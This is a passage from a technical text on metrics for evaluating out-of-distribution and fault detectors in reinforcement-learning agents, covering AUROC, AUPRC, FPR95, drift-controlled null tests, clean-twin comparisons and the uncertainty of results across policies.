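The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the average precision over all detection rates ("recall" is another name for the detection rate). A common way to compute it is to sort the scores from highest to lowest and average the precision at each OOD score. In the example of eight scores, the 6 ranks first, so the precision there is 1. The 4.5 ranks third, after one clean score, so the precision is 2/3. The 3.5 ranks fifth, where the precision is 3/5. The average is 0.76, whereas a useless detector would average about $\pi$, here 3/8.

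If the evaluator collected ten times as many clean steps with the same spread of scores, AUROC would still be 0.80, but AUPRC would drop to 0.43. An AUPRC therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the share of OOD steps. In the lander benchmark, OOD steps make up 334 of the 500 steps in a full-length flight, so a detector with random scores would get an AUPRC of about 0.67 if the evaluator used whole flights. Mittag and colleagues avoid this by pairing each OOD score with one clean score, which brings the chance level to 0.5. *AnomalyClaw* (2026), a study of defect detection in images, solves the problem more simply by listing the share of anomalies beside each AUPRC.

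Many papers recommend AUPRC when OOD cases are rare. *What Information Matters?* (2026), for example, warns that AUROC can then be "overly optimistic" and calls AUPRC more suitable. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this. They searched more than 1.5 million papers for the source of the claim and found that authors often made it without a citation or credited it to papers that had not argued it. They also show what really distinguishes the two measures. If $t$ is the score of a random OOD step, then

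$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\bigl[\alpha(t)\bigr], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\alpha(t)}{\Pr(S>t)}\right],$$

where $\alpha(t)$ is the false-alarm rate with the threshold at $t$, and $\Pr(S>t)$ is the share of all steps, clean or not, that score above $t$. AUPRC divides each false-alarm rate by that share. The share is small at high thresholds, so errors near the top of the ranking count for more.

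With the eight scores, an improved detector might swap the 4.5 with the clean 5 above it, or the 3.5 with the clean 4 above it. Either swap puts one more pair in the right order and raises AUROC to 0.87. The swap near the top raises AUPRC from 0.76 to 0.87, while the lower one raises it only to 0.81.

The choice between the two metrics depends on which errors matter, not just on how rare OOD steps are. If a supervisor can check only the few most suspicious moments of each day, the top of the ranking matters most, and AUPRC fits. If a missed fault could wreck the robot, the OOD steps with low scores matter most, but AUPRC gives them the least weight.

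McDermott and colleagues also warn that when a detector covers several groups of cases, AUPRC can favour doing well on the group with more positives. They simulated two groups, with 5% of cases positive in one and 1% in the other, and repeatedly chose the random change that most improved overall AUPRC. This raised performance in the group with more positives and lowered AUROC in the other. Their tests on real datasets gave mixed results where the two groups had similar rates of positives. If a robot meets most of its faults while stacking cups and few while wiping tables, AUPRC could likewise favour detectors that work well during stacking.

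### Measures at one threshold, and measures of distance

The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the height of the ROC curve at one point. It is the most direct measure for an operator who can tolerate, say, 5% false alarms, but it doesn't measure performance at any other threshold.

FPR95 fixes the detection rate at 95% and measures the false-positive rate at that point. It depends heavily on the lowest-scoring OOD steps, including any that are labeled OOD but look normal. In practice, nobody can set the threshold that gives 95% detection, because doing so requires the scores of faults that haven't happened yet, and the threshold changes from one fault to the next.

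FPR95 also has two incompatible definitions. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found that some papers treat OOD as the positive class and others ID, often without mentioning which. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD samples accepted as familiar when the detector accepts 95% of ID samples, which is the miss rate at 5% false alarms. An evaluator comparing published FPR95 values has to check which definition each paper uses.

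The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, $\max_h |F(h) - G(h)|$. On the ROC plot, it is the greatest vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal. In the small example, a threshold of 3 catches all three OOD scores and two of the five clean ones, so the distance is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. It describes only the threshold that is best when the two error rates have equal weight, and that threshold may produce far too many false alarms. *Bounded AUKS* (Zhang and Du, 2026) points out that the absolute value also hides the direction, so a detector that gives OOD cases low scores can get a large KS distance. The paper drops the absolute value and uses detection rate minus false-alarm rate.

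The p-value that statistical software usually reports with the KS distance means little for an agent. The standard test assumes independent scores, but the scores from an agent's steps are dependent, and with thousands of steps even a trivial difference will look significant.

Histogram overlap is the area that the two histograms share when each has a total area of 1. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. Any difference in shape lowers it, but it doesn't show which set has the higher scores. It also depends on the width of the bars. With very narrow bars, two small samples from the same distribution barely overlap.

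Finally, $d'$ ("d-prime") measures the distance between the two means in units of their typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{ood}} - \mu_{\text{id}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{id}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{ood}}^2)/2}}.$$

If both sets of scores are normally distributed, AUROC equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. But detection scores are often far from normal, and prediction errors can be very large. If the OOD score of 6 in the small example were 60, the detector would be no worse, and AUROC would still be 0.80. However, $d'$ would fall from 1.17 to 0.86, because the outlier increases the spread by a larger factor than the difference between the means.

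The next table gives all the measures for normal scores with equal spread. AUPRC assumes equal numbers of clean and OOD steps.

| $d'$ | AUROC | AUPRC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | FPR95 | KS distance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

A small increase in AUROC can greatly reduce missed detections. At a 95th-percentile threshold, raising the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98 cuts the share of OOD steps missed from 36% to 9%.

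### When the measures disagree

In that table, every measure ranks the three detectors in the same order because the spreads are equal. For an example with unequal spreads, suppose clean scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A uniform fault raises every score by 1 and leaves the spread unchanged, while an erratic fault gives scores with a mean of 2.236 and a standard deviation of 3.

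| Measure | Uniform fault | Erratic fault |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| $d'$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AUPRC, equal numbers | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| KS distance | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Overlap | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| FPR95 | 0.74 | above 0.99 |

By AUROC and $d'$, the two faults are equally easy to detect. At 5% false alarms, the detector catches more than twice as many steps of the erratic fault as of the other, because many of the erratic fault's scores are far above every clean score. By FPR95, the erratic fault is almost undetectable, because more than 5% of its scores are lower than almost every clean score. A threshold that catches 95% of its steps therefore also flags nearly every clean step.

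The two ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 35%. The detector does better on the erratic fault below that rate and on the uniform fault above it. AUROC averages over both regions, and here the differences happen to cancel. The definition of FPR95 also affects the comparison. The survey's definition would give 0.42 instead of nearly 1 for the erratic fault, but both definitions give 0.74 for the uniform fault.

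Something similar happens with real detectors. On the lander, the best detector for dynamics scaling had an AUROC of 0.927, and the best one for the stuck actuator had 0.919. The order reverses under AUPRC, with 0.883 for dynamics scaling and 0.941 for the stuck actuator. Some clean steps must therefore have scored very high on the dynamics-scaling test, and an operator with a strict false-alarm limit would notice them first.

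Gao found that selecting for AUROC can make a monitor worse. In one test, a monitor predicted whether a language model would refuse a request. Gao retrained it to do well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%, which reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold set for 10% false alarms, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and actual false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory and came from test data that Gao had already inspected. A version aimed at false-alarm rates up to 5% reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. The example shows that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions, but it does not show that the training method is reliable.

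AUROC is a sensible default for comparing detectors when nobody yet knows how they will be used, as McDermott and colleagues also argue. Once an operator has set a false-alarm limit, detectors should be compared by their detection rate at that limit. FPR95 suits systems in which a miss is much worse than a needless stop, and precision at a realistic share of OOD steps suits a team that has to investigate every alarm. KS distance, overlap and $d'$ are mainly useful for spotting oddly shaped score distributions. Histograms show these too and take up little space in a paper.

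These disagreements don't always change which detector ranks first. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared 20 confidence scores for classifiers in 48 settings. In 83% of the settings, the score that ranked first on a measure averaged over all thresholds was also in the top group by FPR95. The top group had 4.1 scores on average by FPR95 and 2.5 by the averaged measure, because a single threshold is less able to separate scores that perform similarly. Agreement was much weaker for one of the four types of classifier.

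### Does AUROC ignore the size of the gap?

Another objection, from Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, is that AUROC ignores how far apart the two sets of scores are. Suppose one detector gives every clean image a score near 0 and every OOD image a score near 1, while another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Both have a perfect AUROC, but with the second, a tiny error in the threshold could flag every clean image or miss every OOD one.

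To compute the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), the evaluator rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, moves the threshold across that range, and averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all positions. An AUTC of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, has since adopted the measure. Zhang and Du propose the area under the KS curve (AUKS), which averages the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate over the same range.

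The two are the same measure on different scales. Averaging the share of scores above a threshold over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the mean score, so

$$\text{AUKS} = \bar S_{\text{ood}} - \bar S_{\text{id}}, \qquad \text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - \text{AUKS}}{2}.$$

AUKS and AUTC both reduce to the difference between the two mean scores after rescaling, so their values depend on how the scores are rescaled. Dividing the eight example scores by their maximum, 6, gives an AUKS of 0.28. If the evaluator divided by 60 instead, in case a later fault produced a very high score, AUKS would be 0.028, but a percentile threshold computed on the new scale would raise the same alarms. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations and advise reporting it alongside error rates at a fixed threshold.

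Their experiment shows why the advice is needed. They compared two image detectors, ODIN and SNGP, whose networks were trained on the same familiar pictures. With Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set, ODIN had the better AUROC (0.991 against 0.974) and SNGP the better AUTC (0.26 against 0.34). At the threshold that kept 95% of familiar pictures, ODIN missed 4.3% of the OOD pictures and SNGP missed 14.1%, so someone using a percentile threshold would have chosen the worse detector by relying on AUTC instead of AUROC. On the other two OOD sets, SNGP was ahead on both measures and missed fewer pictures.

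The objection is still partly valid, because a percentile threshold adapts to any rescaling done before calibration but not to drift in the scores afterwards. If motor wear gradually raises all clean scores, a detector with a wide gap between clean and OOD scores can tolerate more drift before false alarms start. The difference between means on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 1 doesn't show how large the gap is relative to that drift. Running the detector on clean rollouts recorded some weeks later would show this.

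Zhang and Du's main proposal, Bounded AUKS, comes closer to what an operator needs. It averages the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate only over plausible thresholds, derived from clean test scores. The lower limit is the median plus a multiple of the typical deviation from it, and the upper limit is a level that about 1% of clean scores should exceed. Multiplying all scores by ten also multiplies both limits by ten and leaves the result unchanged, but squaring the scores would still change it. Zhang and Du developed the measure for finding defects in images, where several recent detectors have AUROCs of about 0.99, while most agent detectors score far lower.

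Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also recommend setting one threshold, from ID data or a separate validation set, and reporting the misses for every OOD set at that threshold. Standard benchmarks evaluate each OOD set separately, and FPR95 in effect uses a new threshold for each. The recommendation applies directly to agents, because a deployed detector has one threshold for everything.

### Test runs that are only partly unfamiliar

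All these measures assume that steps labelled OOD really are OOD. This is often false when an evaluator changes the environment and labels every step in it OOD. In CoinRun with a misplaced coin, for instance, the agent runs through ordinary scenery until the coin comes into view.

If a share $\pi$ of the steps is truly OOD and the rest behave like clean ones, the overall alarm rate is

$$(1-\pi)\,\alpha + \pi D .$$

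With $\pi = 0.1$, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 60%, the alarm rate in the new environment is 0.045 + 0.060 = 0.105, or 10.5%, compared with 5% in the old one. The detector catches most of the out-of-distribution situations, but the evaluator might conclude from this small rise that it barely responds.

The detection rate can't be recovered from the alarm rate without knowing $\pi$, the fraction of steps that are OOD. An alarm rate of 10.5% could also mean that half the steps are OOD and the detector catches 16% of them. Or it could mean that no steps are OOD in any way that matters, and the false-alarm rate on clean steps has doubled because the threshold was set from too few rollouts.

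AUROC shrinks in the same way. If the evaluator labels all the steps OOD, the measured value is $(1-\pi) \times 0.5 + \pi \times \text{AUROC}$, where AUROC is the true value. At $\pi = 0.1$, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.92 would measure 0.54. This may have happened with action-conditioned dynamics on the lander. If the policy commanded the main engine on 30% of the steps after onset and the other steps looked normal, the best detector's measured AUROC of 0.636 would correspond to 0.95 on the affected steps. The 30% is hypothetical, and the formula fits the lander only roughly because earlier faulty steps leave the craft out of place.

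The remedy is to label individual steps, which is easiest during recording. A simulator can log whether the misplaced coin is on the screen. For the stuck actuator, the lander benchmark stores the action the engine carried out, separately from the log that the detectors receive. The evaluator can then split the steps after the fault begins by whether that action matched the command, and report a detection rate for each group.

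### Scores that move in both directions

A detector can also respond strongly to a change and still have an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose clean scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault moves half the scores up by 3 and the other half down by 3. Half the OOD scores then lie above nearly all the clean scores and half lie below, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The histograms would show the problem as two OOD humps on either side of the clean one, and the KS distance would be about 0.41. Scoring each step by its absolute distance from the clean mean would raise the AUROC to 0.97.

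Mittag and colleagues found that a fault in Breakout can push ACTI's comparison of forward and backward likelihoods either up or down. The signed comparison had an AUROC of 0.491, and the negated version had 0.548. (If the only difference were the sign, the two would add up to 1, so the versions must have differed in some other detail.) With the same trained models, the absolute deviation from the normal value at each time step had an AUROC of 0.922.

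Nasvytis and colleagues replaced an AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value. This corrects for a score that always moves the wrong way, but not for one that rises in some out-of-distribution situations and falls in others. When half the scores rise and half fall, the AUROC is 0.5 before and after the correction.

If faults only ever raise the score, measuring deviation in both directions catches fewer of them at the same false-alarm rate, because unusually low clean scores now cause false alarms too. For normally distributed scores, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% means raising the threshold from 1.64 to 1.96 standard deviations. If a fault raises scores by 2 standard deviations, the detector then catches it 52% of the time instead of 64%. The evaluator should use separate development faults to choose between a signed and an absolute score before looking at the test results. Trying both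 on the test set and keeping the better one would make a useless detector look slightly informative.

### Equal false-alarm rates, unequal separation

The follow-up study of fifteen detectors shows that a well-calibrated threshold reveals little about separation. The table below covers seven of the detectors. Mittag and colleagues averaged the results over six environments and compared each OOD score with clean scores from the same time step. Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly similar stretches of a rollout grow apart.

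| Detector | Alarm rate on clean steps | AUROC | AUPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 5.0% | 0.958 | 0.959 | 0.128 |
| PEDM | 4.9% | 0.917 | 0.919 | 0.220 |
| DEXTER | 4.9% | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.206 |
| DEXTER with accumulation | 4.2% | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.285 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.1% | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.385 |
| Kernel density estimate | 4.7% | 0.715 | 0.732 | 0.608 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 5.0% | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.829 |

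ACTI and Lyapunov divergence have the same alarm rate on clean steps, but ACTI has the highest AUROC of the fifteen detectors and Lyapunov divergence has the lowest. To catch 95% of OOD steps, ACTI would flag 13% of clean steps and Lyapunov divergence would flag 83%. On Breakout, Lyapunov divergence had an AUROC of 0.439, below the chance level of 0.5, so its scores tended to fall when a fault began.

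The two versions of DEXTER have nearly the same AUROC, but accumulation improves AUPRC and worsens FPR95, probably because a cumulative sum takes time to build up. Late in a fault, the sum is far above the clean scores, which helps at the top of the ranking. Just after onset it is still low, so catching 95% of the faulty steps requires a lower threshold, which more clean steps exceed. Someone who picked the detector with the fewest alarms on clean steps would have chosen this version, which ranked seventh by AUROC.

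## Checking that the separation is real

A high AUROC means that scores labelled OOD tend to be higher than scores labelled ID, but the fault may not be the cause. Steps after the fault's onset also come later in the rollout, when the lander may have sped up, tilted or reached the ground. Any of these differences could raise the scores, so an evaluator has to rule them out before crediting the detector.

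### How time alone can look like detection

The conventional way to compute AUROC for an agent needs only the faulty rollout. The evaluator labels the steps before onset as ID and the later ones as OOD, then compares the detector's scores on the two groups. A useless detector that outputs only the time step number would get an AUROC of exactly 1 on a lander flight with onset at step 166, whether or not there is a fault, because every step after onset has a higher number than every step before it.

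Many real scores also drift, though less than that. According to Mittag and colleagues, prediction errors typically rise later in an episode, especially near its end or when the agent touches something. Suppose that clean scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that their average is 0 before step 166 and 1 afterwards. Comparing the later scores with the earlier ones then gives an AUROC of 0.76 for a flight with no fault. A fault that adds another 1 to every later score raises the AUROC to 0.92, but it causes only half of the rise in the average score.

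Recent work still labels steps this way. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler relative of DEXTER that computes two statistics, instead of 794, for each ten-step window of a state variable. In their tests, an anomaly begins partway through an episode and lasts until the end. They labelled the transitions before the anomaly begins as ID and the rest as OOD, and computed AUROC from 100 test episodes. DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of the 24 settings with time-correlated noise.

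Drift could have affected the results under this labelling, but we don't know whether it did. One of DEEDEE's two statistics is the average of a state variable over the window, which could change during a normal episode and raise or lower the AUROC. Some of the paper's Reacher results are mildly reassuring. When the noise affected the underlying state, PEDM scored between 0.50 and 0.55 and two general-purpose change detectors scored 0.51 in every setting, so those three scores probably drift little in that task. DEEDEE scored between 0.70 and 0.87 in the same settings, but its score could drift even if the others don't. Applying the same labels to episodes without an anomaly would show whether it does, and this would take little time, since DEEDEE trains in about two seconds.

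### The null test

A null test checks whether the score rises or falls on its own during an episode. The evaluator takes clean rollouts that played no part in building the detector and labels every step from 166 onward as "after onset", even though nothing happened there. The AUROC computed from these false labels is the null AUROC. It will be about 0.5 if the score has no trend. A higher value means the score rises during an episode, and a lower value means it falls.

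Mittag and colleagues ran the null test on the lander for all eight detectors in their benchmark:

| Detector | Null AUROC on clean flights |
|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.812 |
| PEDM | 0.675 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.669 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.661 |
| Time-series features | 0.642 |
| CUSUM | 0.637 |
| Autoencoder | 0.457 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.376 |

Lyapunov divergence reached an AUROC of 0.812, which would look respectable for a detector, even though there was no fault to detect. By contrast, the kernel density estimate's scores fall during a clean flight, probably because successful flights converge on the landing pad, where clean data are dense. Comparing later steps with earlier ones would therefore hide part of a fault's effect on this score.

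The fifteen-detector follow-up repeated the null test in six environments. Eight detectors failed, including PEDM, CUSUM and ACTI, because they separated the falsely labelled steps by a statistically significant margin. It is hard to predict which detectors will fail. PEDM failed, but a simpler detector that also scores next-state prediction error passed. Ensemble disagreement also passed, despite its null AUROC of 0.669 on the benchmark's lander. ACTI failed even though it adjusts its score for the normal level at each time step. It estimates that level by averaging 20 rollouts, which evidently leaves some of the trend in place.

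Comparing steps within an episode can inflate detectors' results, and it can also change their ranking because some detectors drift and others don't. The null test can miss large changes during the flight, since a score that peaks at touchdown and then falls back may give a null AUROC near 0.5. A plot of the average clean score against time would show the peak.

### Comparing a faulty rollout with its clean twin

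The null test measures drift but doesn't remove it. A matched-time comparison removes most of it by taking the ID scores from the same part of a clean rollout:

1. Record a clean rollout and note its random seed.
2. Make a faulty version. For a post-hoc fault, edit a copy of the recording. For a live fault, restart the simulator from the same seed and apply the fault at onset.
3. Run the detector on both rollouts.
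4. Discard the steps before onset from both. The remaining scores from the faulty rollout are the OOD set, and the clean twin's scores at the same step numbers are the ID set.
5. Compute the AUROC for the pair, then average over all pairs.

If one rollout ends before the other, the evaluator should also drop the longer rollout's extra steps so that both sets cover the same period. The detector that outputs the step number then gives both rollouts the same scores, and its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5.

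On the lander, the change of method widened the gap between two detectors. Averaged over the nine faults, the AUROC computed within each flight was 0.935 for PEDM and 0.901 for Lyapunov divergence, so they looked almost equally good. With clean twins, Mittag and colleagues found that PEDM fell to 0.874 and Lyapunov divergence to 0.539, which means that most of the apparent success of Lyapunov divergence came from the passage of time.

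Drift can still affect a matched-time AUROC, but it now makes detectors look worse. AUROC compares every faulty score with every clean score, so step 200 of the faulty flight is compared with step 450 of the clean one as well as with step 200. Suppose that clean scores climb steadily from 0 to 10 after onset and that a fault adds 1 to each. Every faulty score is higher than the clean score at the same step, but the AUROC is only about 0.60 because late clean scores exceed most early faulty ones. Drift favors neither set, since both cover the same steps, but strong drift lowers the AUROC when the fault's effect is small. This is reasonable if the detector will use one threshold throughout the flight.

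### Why subtracting the null AUROC is not enough

An evaluator who has no clean twins might try to subtract the drift instead. Mittag and colleagues give a formula for this:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{adj}} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{raw}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{null}} + 0.5,$$

with any result below 0 or above 1 set to that limit. The raw value is the AUROC computed within each faulty rollout. Adding 0.5 puts a detector whose raw and null values are equal at chance.

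| Detector | Raw | Null | Adjusted | Matched-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.901 | 0.812 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| PEDM | 0.935 | 0.675 | 0.760 | 0.874 |

The adjusted value is 0.05 higher than the matched-time value for Lyapunov divergence and 0.11 lower for PEDM. Mittag and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic for drift in their benchmark, not a substitute for AUROC.

The formula's main weakness is that the effects of drift and of a fault don't add up on the AUROC scale, which stops at 1. In the invented example with normal scores, the raw value was 0.92 and the null value 0.76, so the adjusted value is 0.66. That is too low, because the fault raised the scores by one standard deviation, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. The formula understates the fault's effect most for the best detectors. A detector that separated every faulty step from every earlier step would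 have a raw value of 1, and with a null value of 0.8 its adjusted value would be 0.7 however large the fault's effect was.

### When the twins stop being alike

Twins for a post-hoc fault differ only in the corrupted readings, but a live fault also changes what the agent does next. If the main engine sticks on at step 166, the healthy craft may be touching down at step 300 while the faulty one is still high above the pad. Comparing their scores at that step would then compare different phases of the flight.

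Mittag and colleagues deliberately include the fault's later consequences, so a matched-time AUROC for a live fault measures how detectable the whole altered flight is. Comparing different phases of flight can also hide a fault. If touchdown normally produces high scores, the clean twin's touchdown at step 300 may outscore the faulty craft, which is still in the air. Matching flights by altitude or stage of the task would avoid this, but it would also discard the delay the fault caused, which is a sign of trouble.

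The same seed doesn't always produce the same rollout, even without a fault. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, ran a large robot policy twice in simulation from the same 500 starting states. In 4% of the episodes, one run succeeded and the other failed, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic on a busy processor. An evaluator testing such a policy should compare pairs of fault-free runs from the same seed to measure how far they diverge by chance. On a physical robot, no seed can reproduce a run, so the best available comparison is with many fault-free rollouts at the same point in the task.

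### Checks on the test itself

A mistake in the code that creates the faults can also produce a separation. Mittag and colleagues ran several checks for this in the follow-up.

A faulty rollout with the severity set to zero should be identical to its clean twin. In the follow-up, the largest difference between them was exactly 0. This check can catch subtle errors. For example, if the fault code draws from the agent's random-number generator, it will change the agent's later random actions even when the fault does nothing.

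Another check is to shuffle the logged actions and recompute the scores. A detector that takes only states as input must give the same scores, and the state-only detector in the follow-up did. If shuffling doesn't change the scores of a detector that is supposed to use actions, the detector has learned not to use them.

A block-swap permutation test checks whether the matched-time separation could be a matter of chance. The procedure cuts each faulty rollout and its twin into blocks of 25 steps, and in each block it either keeps the labels "clean" and "faulty" or swaps them, at random. If the fault had no effect on the scores, the real labels should separate them no better than the swapped ones do. Mittag and colleagues repeated the swapping 1,000 times and counted the number of times $k$ that the swapped data gave an AUROC at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

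$$p = \frac{1+k}{1001}.$$

They swapped labels in blocks of 25 steps because neighbouring scores are similar, so a chance difference between two rollouts can last for many steps. Swapping labels one step at a time would break up these differences. The swapped data would then vary too little, and the real result would look more unusual than it is. Blocks of 25 steps may still be too short for live faults, which can separate two flights for hundreds of steps. Swapping the labels of whole rollouts would be safer.

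All fifteen detectors passed the permutation test, including Lyapunov divergence, whose average AUROC was 0.630, so removing drift did not remove every trace of the faults. Passing shows that a detector responds at least slightly to the faults, but not that it responds strongly enough to be useful.

### Length and difficulty can mislead in the same way

Rollout length causes a similar problem when an evaluator scores whole rollouts. A robot usually stops when it succeeds, while a failed attempt runs until the time limit, so any score that accumulates over a rollout tends to be higher for failures. Counting steps alone could then separate failures from successes almost perfectly. Comparing rollouts over the same number of steps removes this effect.

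With language-model agents, task difficulty can be the confounder instead of time. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that one predictor reached an AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent acted, when it could only tell hard tasks from easy ones. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC was exactly 0.500. By the end of a run, AUROC reached 0.77 across all tasks but stayed below 0.58 within a task. Task difficulty dominates the overall figure because 99.9% of the pairs it counts come from different tasks.

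A simple precaution is to run a trivial rule alongside the real detectors. The same paper found that three measures of a run's length beat the best probe of the model's internal activations by 0.071 after one turn, though they were close to chance within a task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested methods for finding the step at which an agent went wrong. The methods did significantly better than rules that always name a fixed position, such as the first step, in only 6 of 30 comparisons. For out-of-distribution detection, the obvious trivial score is the step number, and if a detector can't beat it under the chosen labels, the labels need to change.

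### How many independent observations there are

Once the comparison is fair, the evaluator needs to know how precise the result is. Twenty full-length lander flights contain 6,680 steps after onset, but one policy flew them all and one fitted detector scored them. Another training run would produce a policy that flies differently, with its own clean data and a different detector. More flights by the original policy can't show how much the result would change between training runs.

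As an invented example, suppose a detector's true AUROC varies between policies with a standard deviation of 0.02, and results for single flights by one policy vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table compares the correct standard error with the one an evaluator would get by treating all flights as independent.

| Data | Flights treated as independent | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
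| 1 policy, 20 flights | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| 1 policy, 1,000 flights | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| 10 policies, 20 flights each | 0.004 | 0.007 |

Two hundred flights by ten policies give a much more precise answer than a thousand flights by one. The original benchmark is weaker because it used a single lander policy and computed its confidence intervals by resampling flights, so the intervals describe only how the results would vary for that policy.

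The follow-up used ten policies per environment. Mittag and colleagues averaged each policy's results into one number and used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. The bootstrap draws ten policies at random from the ten in each environment, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall average. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval. With only ten policies, an interval for a single environment tends to be nearly a fifth too narrow if the results are normally distributed. The intervals also don't account for how the detectors might perform in a new environment, because every draw uses the same six.

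The choice of resampling unit can decide whether a result counts as evidence. Li and colleagues tested a way of choosing among rewordings of a robot's instructions and found that it raised the success rate by 10.0 percentage points over a single rewording. The 95% interval was 3.2 to 16.8 points when they resampled only episodes, but widened to −1.6 to 22.0 points, which includes zero, when they also resampled tasks.

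Making many comparisons can also produce false findings. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs, so even if all were equally good, about five pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. Mittag and colleagues avoided this by choosing three comparisons, each between ACTI and one other detector, before they had any detector results. For each policy, they took the difference between the two detectors' results. If neither detector is better, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so flipping the signs at random shows how large an average difference chance can produce. They then adjusted the p-values for the three comparisons.

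### How the ACTI results changed under these controls

ACTI uses two small networks. One uses the current state and the action to predict the change to the next state, and the other uses the next state and the action to predict the change back. The score is based on the difference between the log-likelihoods that the two networks give to the observed transition. Some normal transitions are hard to predict in either direction, and Mittag and colleagues hoped that the difference would cancel this shared difficulty and leave only the unusual transitions.

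They compared ACTI with STI, ACTI-Forward and PEDM. STI is a version of ACTI that doesn't receive the action, and ACTI-Forward is a version that has only the forward network. The forward network has the same architecture and training in ACTI and ACTI-Forward, and their scores go through the same per-step calibration and 20-step averaging, so any difference between them should come from the backward network.

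| Comparison | Difference in AUROC (95% interval) | Difference in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI minus STI | +0.010 (0.008 to 0.011) | +0.010 |
| ACTI minus ACTI-Forward | −0.002 (−0.004 to 0.001) | −0.004 |
| ACTI minus PEDM | +0.041 (0.037 to 0.044) | +0.040 |

In a pilot study with one policy and labels within each episode, giving the networks the action seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09. With clean twins and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010. Both the metric and the number of policies changed between the two studies, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing drift. The null test suggests that drift played a part, because ACTI separated the falsely labelled clean steps and STI did not. Drift would then inflate ACTI's advantage whenever an evaluator compares later steps with earlier ones.

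The remaining gain is small but consistent. Mittag and colleagues suggest that it is small because their policies nearly always take the same action in a given state, so the action adds little information. The gain might be larger for a policy with more varied behaviour.

The backward network gave no measurable benefit. ACTI-Forward had a slightly better AUPRC (p = 0.008) and raised its first alarm about two steps sooner, while the difference in AUROC was not significant. The two detectors may not be equally good, but the interval puts any advantage for ACTI at about 0.001 at most. Mittag and colleagues suggest that per-step calibration may already remove most of the shared difficulty, and that the two networks may make similar errors because they learn from the same transitions. They recommend ACTI-Forward over ACTI, the detector the paper set out to test.

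Most of the benefit seems to come from how ACTI processes its scores. At the middle severity, averaging over 20 steps raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, four times the gain from including the action. ACTI's lead of 0.041 over PEDM is about the size of the gain from averaging, and Mittag and colleagues describe PEDM's score as a one-step prediction error, with no averaging. Giving PEDM the same 20-step average and per-step calibration would show how much of the lead comes from ACTI's networks.

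The same three researchers wrote the benchmark and the follow-up, and both rely on the same software, so a bug in it could affect all the matched-time results. They published a negative result about their own main idea, which makes a bias towards ACTI less likely. Work by other researchers on language-model agents supports the need for matched comparisons, but no independent group has yet replicated the size of the drift effect in reinforcement learning.

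## Measuring alarms at the chosen threshold

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but an installed alarm uses only one. If that threshold is higher than the scores of nearly all faulty cases, the alarm misses nearly all of those cases, however well the detector ranks them above normal ones.

### The best ranking and the slowest alarm

The lander benchmark contains a clear case of good ranking and poor alarms. Mittag and colleagues measured the delay from the start of each fault to the first alarm, and recorded 334 steps if no alarm came before the flight ended. The table averages the results over the nine faults. The last two columns give the faults on which each detector was quickest and slowest.

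| Detector | AUROC | Mean delay (steps) | Quickest fault | Slowest fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 | 115.0 | 334.0 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 224.7 |
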